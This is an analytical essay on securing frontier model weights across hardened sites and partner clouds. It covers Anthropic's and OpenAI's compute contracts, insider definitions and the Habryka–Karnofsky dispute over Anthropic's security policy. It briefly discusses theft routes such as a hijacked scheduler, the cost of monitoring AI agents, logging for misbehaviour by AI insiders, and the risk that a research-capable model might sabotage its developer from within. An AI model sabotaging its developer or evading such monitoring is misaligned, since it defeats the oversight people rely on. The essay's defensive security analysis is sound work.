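Demand also varies. If engineers start twice as many agents at the busiest hour as they do on average, a site that can handle 55,000 agents at the peak will serve 27,500 on average. The lab can fill the quiet hours with synthetic data or small experiments, which is one advantage of running internal inference and research on the same chips. Epoch AI finds that large sites draw only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. That leaves some slack, but chips under repair can't be used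 to meet peak demand.

When demand exceeds the capacity a lab has planned for, the lab has to rent more at short notice. Sacra, a company that analyzes private firms, reports that Anthropic attributed a fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing. Epoch's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's total computing bill for that quarter at nearly $10 billion. If the $5 billion all fell in that quarter, about half of the bill was for short-term capacity. A hardened site cannot expand at such short notice, because the shielding and vetted staff have to be in place first.

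A lab also can't freely swap one kind of chip for another. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2, Abilene on Nvidia chips, and Google's sites mostly on Google's own TPUs. Each kind needs its own version of the serving software, tuned to its memory and to the links between chips. Anthropic can run work on several kinds, but the software for doing so took years to build, according to the S-1, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Spare chips at New Carlisle are therefore useful for a new model only after engineers have made it run well on Trainium.

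Chip counts can mislead for the same reason. The 500,000 Trainium2 chips in New Carlisle's first seven buildings equal 300,000 H100-equivalents, while the 50,000 Nvidia chips in one building at Abilene equal 127,000, so each Nvidia chip does about as much arithmetic as four Trainium2 chips. Even H100-equivalents are only a rough guide to inference, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a separate index, introduced in November 2026, to account for both.

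Monitoring the agents also takes up capacity. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported that OpenAI put the computing needed to monitor its models at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, with large differences between kinds of work. If the monitors run on the reserved chips, the example's 55,000 agents become about 46,000. A lab would need this extra computing wherever its replicas ran, so it is not a disadvantage specific to a hardened site.

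### Sending everything else away

The best case for a single site starts with the fact that customer traffic can run on partner clouds instead. Those clouds already host the models customers use, so moving more traffic there exposes no new model, although it may add copies of an old one. An in-house model like Anthropic's Model 2 has no customer traffic to move.

Most experiments can also run outside the hardened site, as long as they use smaller or weaker models. The site would then hold the main training run, the replicas for reinforcement learning and for serving staff and agents, and research that requires access to the strongest model's internals. On Anthropic's figures, that seems feasible at New Carlisle today. The agents' inference would probably take up a few percent of the campus. Even if the 12% figure were all inference, that inference would take up only about a fifth of the campus.

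This arrangement sends a lot of text between sites, because agents in the hardened site would control experiments elsewhere. The lab also has to sort its jobs by which weights they use. Many labs may not do this now, since a researcher who can use any model on any free chip has little reason to keep track. But sorting jobs requires software and discipline, which a lab can put in place much faster than it can build a new campus.

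The labs differ in how easily they could do this. Press reports suggest that customers use about half of OpenAI's computing, so it could free more chips by moving them elsewhere. But its fleet is more spread out and Abilene is a smaller part of it, so a given amount of internal use would take up more of the campus.

### Demand from automated research

The main argument against a single site is that internal use could outgrow it. Anthropic's internal use of agents rose quickly in 2026. The company said Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August (Campbell, 2026), up from under 1% in February (凤凰网). Claude leads a piece of work when it does most of it from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Anthropic used Claude itself to grade the work, so the exact percentage may be off, but grading error is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

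Anthropic appears to want much more internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI systems to improve AI systems, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan works, the amount of internal inference will no longer depend on how many engineers the lab employs. Agents can start other agents, and the lab will want to keep adding them as long as each one's contribution to research is worth more than it costs to run.

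Udinmwen put spending on coding agents by OpenAI's heaviest internal users at up to $23,000 a day each. If a thousand researchers spent that much every day, the total would be $8.4 billion a year, about a sixth of the roughly $50 billion of computing that Epoch AI reports OpenAI has committed to in 2026. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has been tripling its power every year, which suggests an average of about 3.5 gigawatts over 2026. A sixth of that is nearly 600 megawatts, or about 70% of Abilene. The $23,000 may reflect customer prices rather than the cost of the computing, in which case the real share is smaller. Even so, ordinary adoption by existing staff could plausibly expand a lab's internal use from a small corner of a campus to most of it, without any fully automated researcher.

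The largest sites are growing too. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months (a factor of 3.3 a year), and the record for power has doubled every ten (a factor of 2.3). Josh You finds that Anthropic's spending on computing roughly quadruples each year and OpenAI's roughly triples. On these trends, the computing capacity of the largest site would keep up with OpenAI's spending and gradually fall behind Anthropic's.

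But different companies have held the record for largest campus, and no lab can move its hardened site to whichever campus is currently the largest. Each site grows in jumps with long waits between them, while internal demand can jump within weeks when a better model arrives. Epoch AI expects the next expansion of New Carlisle, to 1,925 megawatts, in March 2028. At Abilene, OpenAI planned to grow to 2.1 gigawatts and then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and Microsoft has since taken the site next door. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that campuses take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation.

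A lab can respond by rationing the strongest model, giving it only to the agents that benefit most and running the others on a weaker model in a partner's cloud. This works well if most research tasks do not need the best model, but it works badly if that model's advantage compounds over long tasks. The 12-point gap between Model 2 and Mythos 5 on Anthropic's test of research ability suggests the choice of model already matters for research.

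The second premise therefore holds for Anthropic's present use if the company is willing to move other work out of New Carlisle. It is less certain for OpenAI at Abilene. The premise gets weaker as research becomes more automated, because a lab will always have a use for more agents than its site can run. The site will then need enough room for the lab to keep up with rivals who run their agents on every chip they can rent.

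## What cloud partnerships give the lab and the provider

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, so a lab that runs out of room at its hardened site will usually turn to a company it already pays. The third premise is that these partners protect weights less well than the hardened site does. The contracts are the natural place to start checking this. Anthropic described its largest contracts in October 2026, when it filed to go public, and the public accounts of them give many details about money but almost none about security.

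### Anthropic's four largest cloud suppliers

The terms below come from two accounts of Anthropic's filings, Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) and Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach |
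| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or in part, for capacity it never delivers |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three amounts even if it doesn't use the chips. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, and SpaceX can also end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

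Companies usually announce capacity separately from price. Anthropic has said its Amazon agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts, nearly five times the current size of New Carlisle, and its Microsoft agreement covers up to 1 gigawatt. In October 2025, Anthropic announced access to up to a million Google TPU chips.

The SpaceX deal grew fastest. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data center, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), which draws on the two companies' filings, reports that by June the deal covered about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. It reports that by October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month, which applies once SpaceX completes delivery. Anthropic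 expects that in December.

Besides these four, Anthropic also buys from the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. Akamai, which runs a large network of servers, has reported a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the filings and found that this commitment does not appear in Anthropic's prospectus. So readers can't work out from the prospectus alone which companies might host a copy of Claude.

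### What the press totals count

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $542 billion to $900 billion, mostly because reporters added up different items. The October filing included a table of obligations but left the totals blank, so reporters had to calculate their own.

Forlini added $417 billion of signed deals to a separate estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity, due between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Downing and Mowshowitz both gave roughly $800 billion. Adding the TPU estimate and $161.2 billion of equipment leases from the chip maker Broadcom to Kahn's cloud purchases gives $761 billion to $786 billion, so the $800 billion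 figure probably covers something like all three.

Anthropic filled in its table in November. The total was $895.4 billion at first and $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total covers purchases and leases of all kinds but leaves out the TPU estimate. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the first figure depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. Anthropic has little chance of getting out of the remaining $680 billion or so.

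### Paying for capacity in many places

None of the terms made public so far requires Anthropic to run its in-house models with any particular supplier. It could keep its strongest weights on one Amazon campus and use the other suppliers for everything else.

The amounts make this awkward, though. Sean spreads each contract's minimum payments evenly over its term and gets about $11 billion a year for Amazon, $16.5 billion for Google and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. SpaceX at its full rate adds about $37 billion, which leaves Amazon with only 15% of the total. The split is crude, since payments will not be even and older Amazon contracts may fall outside the figure, but it suggests that New Carlisle now provides far less than the 40% of Anthropic's computing that it did in December 2025. If customers still use less than a third of Anthropic's computing, the company needs a lot of research that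 can run without its best model, or it will be paying for idle chips.

Amazon has also tied investment to computing capacity. It has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in further financing, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. Zinner describes similar conditions on money from Google. A lab in this position has reasons unrelated to security for spreading its work across suppliers.

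The length of a contract also matters for security. A lab would have little reason to build shielded rooms in a data center that the landlord can take back in 90 days. A ten-year agreement like Amazon's can justify the construction, but the SpaceX agreements can't, at least on the terms described so far.

Short leases also mean that the machines may soon pass to other customers. SpaceX told the American securities regulator in June that, if Anthropic left, its capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". Chips that had run Claude could then be running someone else's programs within days. Cloud providers routinely clear machines between tenants, but a lab with valuable weights has to be sure that they do it properly every time.

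A contract with one cloud company may put the weights in another company's building. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from third parties was running late, according to Sean. It is not public whether any of Anthropic's Microsoft capacity is rented this way. If some is, Anthropic may have no direct contract with the people who guard the building.

### The software that assigns the work

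Anthropic manages its computing "as a single, fungible pool", according to the prospectus, quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Fungible means that any part can stand in for any other. The pool includes Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic runs it with software it calls its "proprietary orchestration layer", which Forlini describes as a kind of router that assigns work to chips and providers. The software lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier.

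A fungible pool can coexist with a weight enclave, even though chips inside an enclave must not be interchangeable with chips outside it. The scheduler already has to track which models have working software for which chips, and a rule that a certain model may load only on machines in a certain building is the same sort of restriction. Anthropic may well have such rules, but it has not published them.

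The scheduler is also a useful target for attackers. Someone who controlled it could order a new replica at the least protected site in the pool, and the lab's own systems would deliver the weights there. A lab with a hardened site would therefore want a second check that the scheduler can't override. For example, the system that holds the keys to the weights could release those keys only to machines inside the enclave.

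### Suppliers that are also competitors

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop their own models. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its three main cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and may learn things about its business and computing needs that help them compete.

The warning about priorities concerns supply. A lab that sends its overflow work to a rival could get chips late or not at all just when a new model has doubled demand. This worry clearly applies to SpaceX, although the warning Forlini quotes is about the other three. SpaceX says in its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, one of the two sites in the Anthropic deal.

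The warning about what suppliers learn concerns business information, much of which they can collect without reading any weights. A cloud provider knows how many chips a lab uses and how much power they draw. Training and inference tend to draw power in different patterns, so the provider might notice when a large training run begins. If the lab uses a hardened site it doesn't own, the site's owner can learn the same things.

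Neither warning is about a supplier stealing the weights. Prospectuses list everything that might conceivably hurt shareholders, so the warnings are also weak evidence of how likely the harm is. The large cloud companies have strong reasons not to copy a tenant's weights. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April. They are owed at least $231 billion between them, and both sell Claude to their own customers. A company caught doing so would put all of that at risk, along with the trust of every other tenant.

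Those incentives apply to the company, but they do little to restrain a technician who has taken money from a foreign intelligence service. That is why the dispute over Anthropic's safety policy is about cloud providers' employees.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI buys from a similar group of companies. In October 2025, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing. OpenAI has valued its partnership with Oracle, for up to 4.5 gigawatts, at more than $300 billion over five years. OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025, and the two companies added $100 billion to it over eight years in February 2026.

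These announcements total nearly $690 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's total at $750 billion in September, and smaller suppliers such as CoreWeave could account for the difference. The announcements give much less detail than Anthropic's filing about what OpenAI owes if it uses less than agreed, or how it could end the agreements.

At Abilene, OpenAI depends on both Oracle and Crusoe, the developer that built the campus. To turn one of the buildings there into a weight enclave, OpenAI would need Oracle's agreement and probably Crusoe's.

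### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology

Microsoft also has a license to OpenAI's technology. For a hardened site, the license matters more than the price of the computing, because a company with a right to the model might also have a right to a copy of it.

Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. This includes models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop its models, last only through 2030 or until an independent panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

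The companies placed models meant only for internal use in the research category, so Microsoft did get rights that cover in-house models, but with the earlier end date. However, the same passage excludes model weights and inference code from the research category. This could mean that everything about an in-house model counts as research, including its weights, or that Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights of every model through 2032. The first reading is more natural, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention in-house models, but the announcement's wording allows either.

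Microsoft and OpenAI changed their deal again in April 2026. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud. Their summary of the changes did not mention research methods or in-house models, so outsiders can't tell whether the earlier terms on those still apply.

Microsoft could hold a license to use a model for years without having the weights on its own machines. But if it can require OpenAI to hand over the weights of an in-house model, OpenAI's hardened site protects only OpenAI's copy, and the model's security also depends on how well Microsoft protects the other one. The 2025 announcement attached "appropriate safety guardrails" to Microsoft's use of models built after AGI. Those could include security requirements, but the companies did not say whether they do.

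### How a provider and its customer divide the work

Cloud companies split security duties with their customers under what they call a shared responsibility model. Amazon handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides a machine among customers. A customer that rents machines handles security "in" the cloud, which covers the operating system, its own programs, its accounts and its encryption settings. A customer that buys a finished service instead has fewer duties, because the provider runs more of the software.

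Suppose a lab rents machines from a cloud provider to run an in-house model, and an intruder steals an engineer's password and uses it to copy the weights. The lab is at fault, and the same theft could have happened at a site it owned if it had secured accounts just as carelessly. If a technician instead attaches a device to a server, or an administrator installs altered low-level software on it, the provider is at fault, and the lab may never notice the tampering.

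Renting therefore leaves the lab with its own half of the job and gives away the half that matters most against a state.

The provider may still do that half well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have guarded data centers for many years, and a lab building its first site could easily do worse. The third premise compares their real operations, which outsiders can partly see, with a purpose-built site that is still mostly a plan.

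### What is public about the security terms

The filings are little help on security because they omit the main contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits that Anthropic published with its prospectus. They include a chip lease, a credit agreement and two office leases, but no cloud hosting agreement. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts it did publish.

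That silence has an innocent explanation. American rules generally let a company keep ordinary business contracts private unless its business substantially depends on them. SpaceX relied on this rule in June when it explained why it had not filed its Anthropic agreements. A lab with excellent protections would also be foolish to publish details that attackers could study. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the silence whether the terms are strong or weak.

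Four kinds of term would matter most to a lab with weights to protect:

| Term | Public | Reasonable to infer | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter the building | Providers' general rules, such as Amazon's requirement that employees justify their need for access | The provider's technicians or contractors go in to repair machines | How the provider vets them, and whether the lab can refuse someone |
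| Who administers the machines | The standard division of duties | The provider runs most of the control plane | Which administrators can reach the lab's machines, and which tasks the lab has taken over |
| What the lab may inspect | Outside auditors' reports, which providers share with customers | A customer this large can negotiate for more | Whether the lab may examine the building, the low-level software or the access records |
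| What happens after a breach | Standard promises to notify customers, standard limits on damages, and Anthropic's exit rights | The lab would hear about a theft that the provider detected | Deadlines, compensation, and whether a theft of weights would let the lab leave |

Having a building to itself only partly helps a lab control who enters. Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, which keeps out other customers' equipment and staff, but SpaceX owns the building and presumably decides who works there. Controlling entry is harder at Colossus 2, because SpaceX trains its own models on the same site.

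A lab could gain the most by bargaining over how the provider administers the machines. A provider can rent out whole machines with none of its own software running beside the customer's, and it can require two of its employees to approve any change. Neither measure requires a new building, and a lab could already have both without outsiders knowing.

Cloud customers normally rely on reports by outside auditors, who check whether the provider follows its own stated procedures. Those procedures may work well against criminals without being designed for the attackers that RAND's SL4 or SL5 is meant to stop. Banks in the European Union have stronger rights. Rules that took effect in January 2025 require a bank's contract for critical computing services to let the bank and its supervisors enter, inspect and audit. Cloud companies have therefore already had to accept such terms from some customers,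 and a lab that spends over $10 billion a year is in a good position to ask for them too.

The breach terms in Anthropic's cloud contracts are poorly suited to the theft of model weights. Anthropic can leave Google, Amazon or Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach of contract and fails to remedy it. After a theft, the supplier could fix the security flaw but could not get the weights back, and whether the fix would count as a remedy depends on wording nobody outside the companies has seen. The SpaceX agreements are better for Anthropic because it can leave after the fixed periods end without proving a breach.

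Compensation from the provider would not repair the damage either. Amazon's standard customer agreement limits its liability to what the customer paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months. Anthropic has surely negotiated its own terms, but even a full year of its average minimum payments to Amazon, about $11 billion, might be small next to the value of its best model, and a hostile state that had stolen the model would still have it.

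A cloud provider's public promises about customer data don't show how well it protects a lab's model. In its documentation for Bedrock, the service through which it sells access to Claude and other models, Amazon has told customers that the companies that make the models cannot see their prompts. To ensure this, Amazon copies each model into accounts that its Bedrock team runs and the model's maker cannot enter. This protects customers such as hospitals and banks from the lab, but it also leaves a working copy of the lab's model in an account the lab can't inspect. Any promise about how Amazon guards that copy would have to come from a separate contract.

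## Whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders

The main cloud contracts are secret, so a lab's published safety policy is the best public guide to what it expects of its hosts. Anthropic has listed the attackers it aims to stop, excluding a group it calls "sophisticated insiders". If that group includes Amazon's data center staff, Anthropic has not promised to stop them; otherwise its promise covers them, and it may not be able to keep it.

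### Three meanings of the word

People define an insider in at least three ways. The employment definition covers anyone who works for the lab. The authorized-access definition covers anyone with permission to use the weights, regardless of employer. The physical-access definition covers anyone who can reach the machines that hold the weights, even without permission to read the weights. The table applies these definitions to four people.

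| Person | Works for the lab | Has permission to use the weights | Can reach the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab engineer who maintains the serving software | Yes | Yes, usually for a limited time | Rarely |
| Cloud technician who replaces failed servers | No | No | Yes |
| Cloud executive | No | Unclear | Can send others |
| Contractor who repairs the cooling | No | No | Sometimes, usually with an escort |

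The cloud provider's technician is the hardest employee to classify as an insider or an outsider. The lab did not hire the technician or give them permission to read anything, but they handle the hardware inside the servers.

A defense that works against one kind of insider can be useless against another. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person rule for access to the company's model weights. An employee who wants access has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. This is a good control on engineers, but it doesn't stop a technician who attaches a device to a server, because the technician doesn't request access.

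### The ASL-3 standard and the change of May 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the ASL-3 security standard, it aims to be "highly protected" against most attackers who want to steal weights. These attackers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. They also include state programs that attack widely, but not those that single out Anthropic.

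The disputed words are in a footnote to the phrase "internal employees". In the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to mitigating most insider risk, with an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On May 14, 2025, it widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who has access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights", and a basic insider as one without such access. The terms refer to access rather than skill, so an unskilled employee with the right permissions counts as sophisticated.

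Anthropic (2026) lists the change on its policy page as a minor revision. Eight days after it took effect, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The significance of the change depends on how many people can request access, which Anthropic has not published. The change also affects attackers who are still on the list, because a criminal group that takes over an engineer's account gets the engineer's access.

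Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, ASL-3 was meant mainly to keep people with basic technical training from using a model to make weapons of mass destruction. That danger would become serious only if many people had an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one by getting around the public version's safeguards than by theft, so the few employees able to steal the weights hardly affected the risk. Second, the standard also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic's concern there was that the model might sabotage the company from within, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

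A separate clause covered hosts and required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even on a partner's machines. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that partners must have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, protection against insider threats, audit logs and approval for each model deployment. It did not explain how it checks that they do. Its list of attack routes includes attacks on cloud providers, but its examples of physical attacks are office break-ins and coercion of employees, with no mention of data centers.

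### Habryka's argument

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that these promises don't fit the way Anthropic hosts its models. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for those of its cloud providers.
2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers.
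3. A senior executive at one of these companies could get an espionage team physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with physical access could extract the weights.

So Anthropic is probably breaking its promise. Jason Clinton, its deputy head of information security, replied on the forum to defend the company's compliance. Holden Karnofsky, who works on its safety policy, also replied, but argued mostly about what the policy covers.

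### What Anthropic promised

Karnofsky answered that the threat was out of scope because the May change had excluded sophisticated insiders. On that view, cloud provider staff with access to the weights are insiders, even though another company employs them. He cited a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that counts vendors and repair staff with regular access as insiders. Grouping these people with a lab's own staff makes practical sense, since people with authorized access are hard to defend against wherever they work.

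Habryka replied that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, whereas readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and thought there would be more insiders at Anthropic than outside it.

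The text favors Habryka's reading. The footnote's definition of insiders depends on the words "internal employees", and Anthropic's explanation of the change mentions the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. If Anthropic had meant to exclude the staff of three other companies, that explanation would have been the natural place to mention them.

Karnofsky then narrowed the disagreement. He said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and he did not know why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights". A cloud technician usually has access to the systems but no permission to read the weights, so on this narrower reading the technician is not a sophisticated insider and the promise applies. Karnofsky accepted this later in the exchange, writing that he thought of such partner employees as in scope. His impression was that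 Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

For technicians, the dispute shifted from whether the word "insider" covers them to whether they could succeed in stealing the weights. The status of executives remained unclear. The head of a cloud company falls under the exception for insiders if that person has authorized access to Claude's weights, but Habryka found it strange to call Microsoft's chief executive an Anthropic insider.

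Anthropic can decide for itself whether a cloud provider's staff formally count as insiders. Under the 2025 policy, where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of its chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy. That judgment may determine whether the company complied, but it doesn't change what a provider's technician is able to do.

### Where the weights are and how Anthropic protects them there

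Habryka inferred that the weights were spread across many sites because customers could use Claude in many cloud regions. This is good evidence, though it may overstate the number of sites, because a provider can accept a request in one region and answer it from another. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky disputed Habryka's point.

Clinton replied publicly that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including clouds, and has made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant even a provider's senior executives could not extract the weights. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May change resolved the concern.

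The answers are consistent, but together they are less reassuring than the public reply alone. Anthropic can apply one standard everywhere while that standard leaves out some of the people who control the machines. Clinton's statement is some evidence of compliance, since he was in a position to know and a false claim could hurt the company badly, but it includes nothing outsiders can check.

In a postscript, Habryka also guessed that Microsoft's data centers were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so a wider range of attackers might get into them. He said he was not at all confident of this.

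### Whether an executive would order a theft

Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. If the 6% held steady each year, the chance over three years would be about 17%.

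The guess covered the year to November 2026. Nobody can easily score it, because a successful thief would keep quiet.

Habryka also gave an example in which theft could be profitable. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing Claude raised the chance of that by ten percentage points. The theft would then be worth about 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, it would be profitable only if getting caught cost the company less than 30% of its value. Habryka thought such a situation could arise within months.

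The example leaves out several deterrents. The executives would risk prison, which a share price does not reflect, and they would need everyone they involved to stay silent. Amazon and Google would also be stealing from a company in which they have invested billions. Habryka compared the idea to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which a large company committed a serious crime for commercial gain. That precedent makes such a theft hard to rule out, but 6% a year still seems high for the models of 2025.

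An attacker's willingness does not matter much to the promise, though, because Anthropic said it would withstand corporate espionage teams and did not limit this to teams with a strong motive. Habryka said he was less concerned about Claude's security than about whether the policy meant anything.

### Whether physical access is enough

The charge now rests on the premise that a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. Habryka argued that a team with unlimited access to a running server could get at its memory without too much difficulty. He cited a paper in which Anthropic itself listed the hardware protections needed to prevent this, most of which were not yet standard in data centers. Karnofsky guessed that people who can log in to the same machines but have no permission to use the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out, though he said he was not confident. The answer depends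 on what data the hardware can protect from its owner, and neither offered a test on a real server.

A hostile state could exploit the same weakness by bribing or threatening one technician, without any help from an executive. Anthropic excluded this attack from ASL-3 in both 2025 versions of its policy, because a state that recruits someone to steal Claude is targeting the company. This exclusion matters more than the dispute over corporate spies when choosing between a hardened site and partner clouds. Even if Anthropic keeps every ASL-3 promise, its hosts may be vulnerable to the attackers a hardened site is meant to stop.

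### What the labs' policies said in 2026

Habryka suggested an explicit exception for the major cloud providers. Failing that, he suggested defining "insider" or using a different word for the excluded group. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, but Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, predicted that some readers would be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments".

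By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer included the requirement to document how models meet the standard on partners' machines. The remaining provisions are more general. The officer in charge of the policy reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it, and the company commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

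Version 3.4 extends the word "insiders" to AI systems. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and search them for worrying behavior by both human and AI insiders. It also recommends that labs restrict what their employees and contractors can do, including the chief executive, but it does not mention a cloud provider's technicians.

Under one of its recommendations, companies in a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. This would partly grant Habryka's request for an exception. If such a regime covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic could openly stop planning for theft by their executives, but it would still have to plan for a technician who secretly works for someone else.

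According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still counted corporate espionage as in scope and sophisticated insiders as out of scope. Anthropic wrote that no leading developer could yet stop such insiders or states with novel attacks. It also expected its exposure to grow as it added computing from providers whose security was unevenly developed. This admission supports the third premise, though it concerns differences among providers and doesn't name any of them.

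The same post lists ten protections for the weights. Several apply to cloud accounts: limits on where the weights may be stored, hourly logins for powerful accounts, and a block on sensitive operations from unapproved locations. These should stop many people who try to get in through the network, but they do much less against someone who physically opens the server. Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of the ten protections, so readers can't tell whether any concern hosts.

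In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended security levels from RAND's scale, up to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Using the scale does not settle who counts as an insider. A participant in the Habryka discussion searched RAND's 2024 report and found that "insider" almost always meant employees, although one passage gave employees only as an example. The question is less pressing for Google, which runs its own cloud and employs many of the people in its data centers.

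OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lists the kinds of security controls that a highly capable model needs, such as access management and supply-chain security. Neither it nor Anthropic's 2025 framework defined insiders clearly enough to settle whether a cloud provider's technician counts as one. Labs revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so the 2025 texts are a weak guide to either company's present rules.

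### A model much stronger than those of 2025

Karnofsky limited his reply to the models of the time. He was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, who cannot order a search of an Amazon data center. He conceded that theft through a host could add real risk once models were more capable.

That condition is close to being met, if it has not been already. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026. A rival or a state that stole such a model could use it for research to catch up, as well as for products. This makes Anthropic's 2025 argument that theft mattered little for research models much weaker, though the company's concern about sabotage still applies.

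Anthropic accepts this once a model could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or once AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress. Developers should then be able to argue strongly that theft would not help even a leading state cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about RAND's SL4. Developers should also be able to withstand malicious insiders with the highest level of access.

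However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. It plans to fund ambitious security research and log its AI development. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, it would follow the recommendations, delaying development if necessary. Its 2025 policy was firmer and required protection against state-level thieves for any model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. But in the May version, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk.

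Clinton's reply is also out of date. He wrote that Anthropic would eventually "do so for ASL-4+", apparently meaning that it would set separate terms for hosts at the higher levels. Since the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has used ASLs only for safeguards it already has, so the current policy has no ASL-4 standard that could include such terms.

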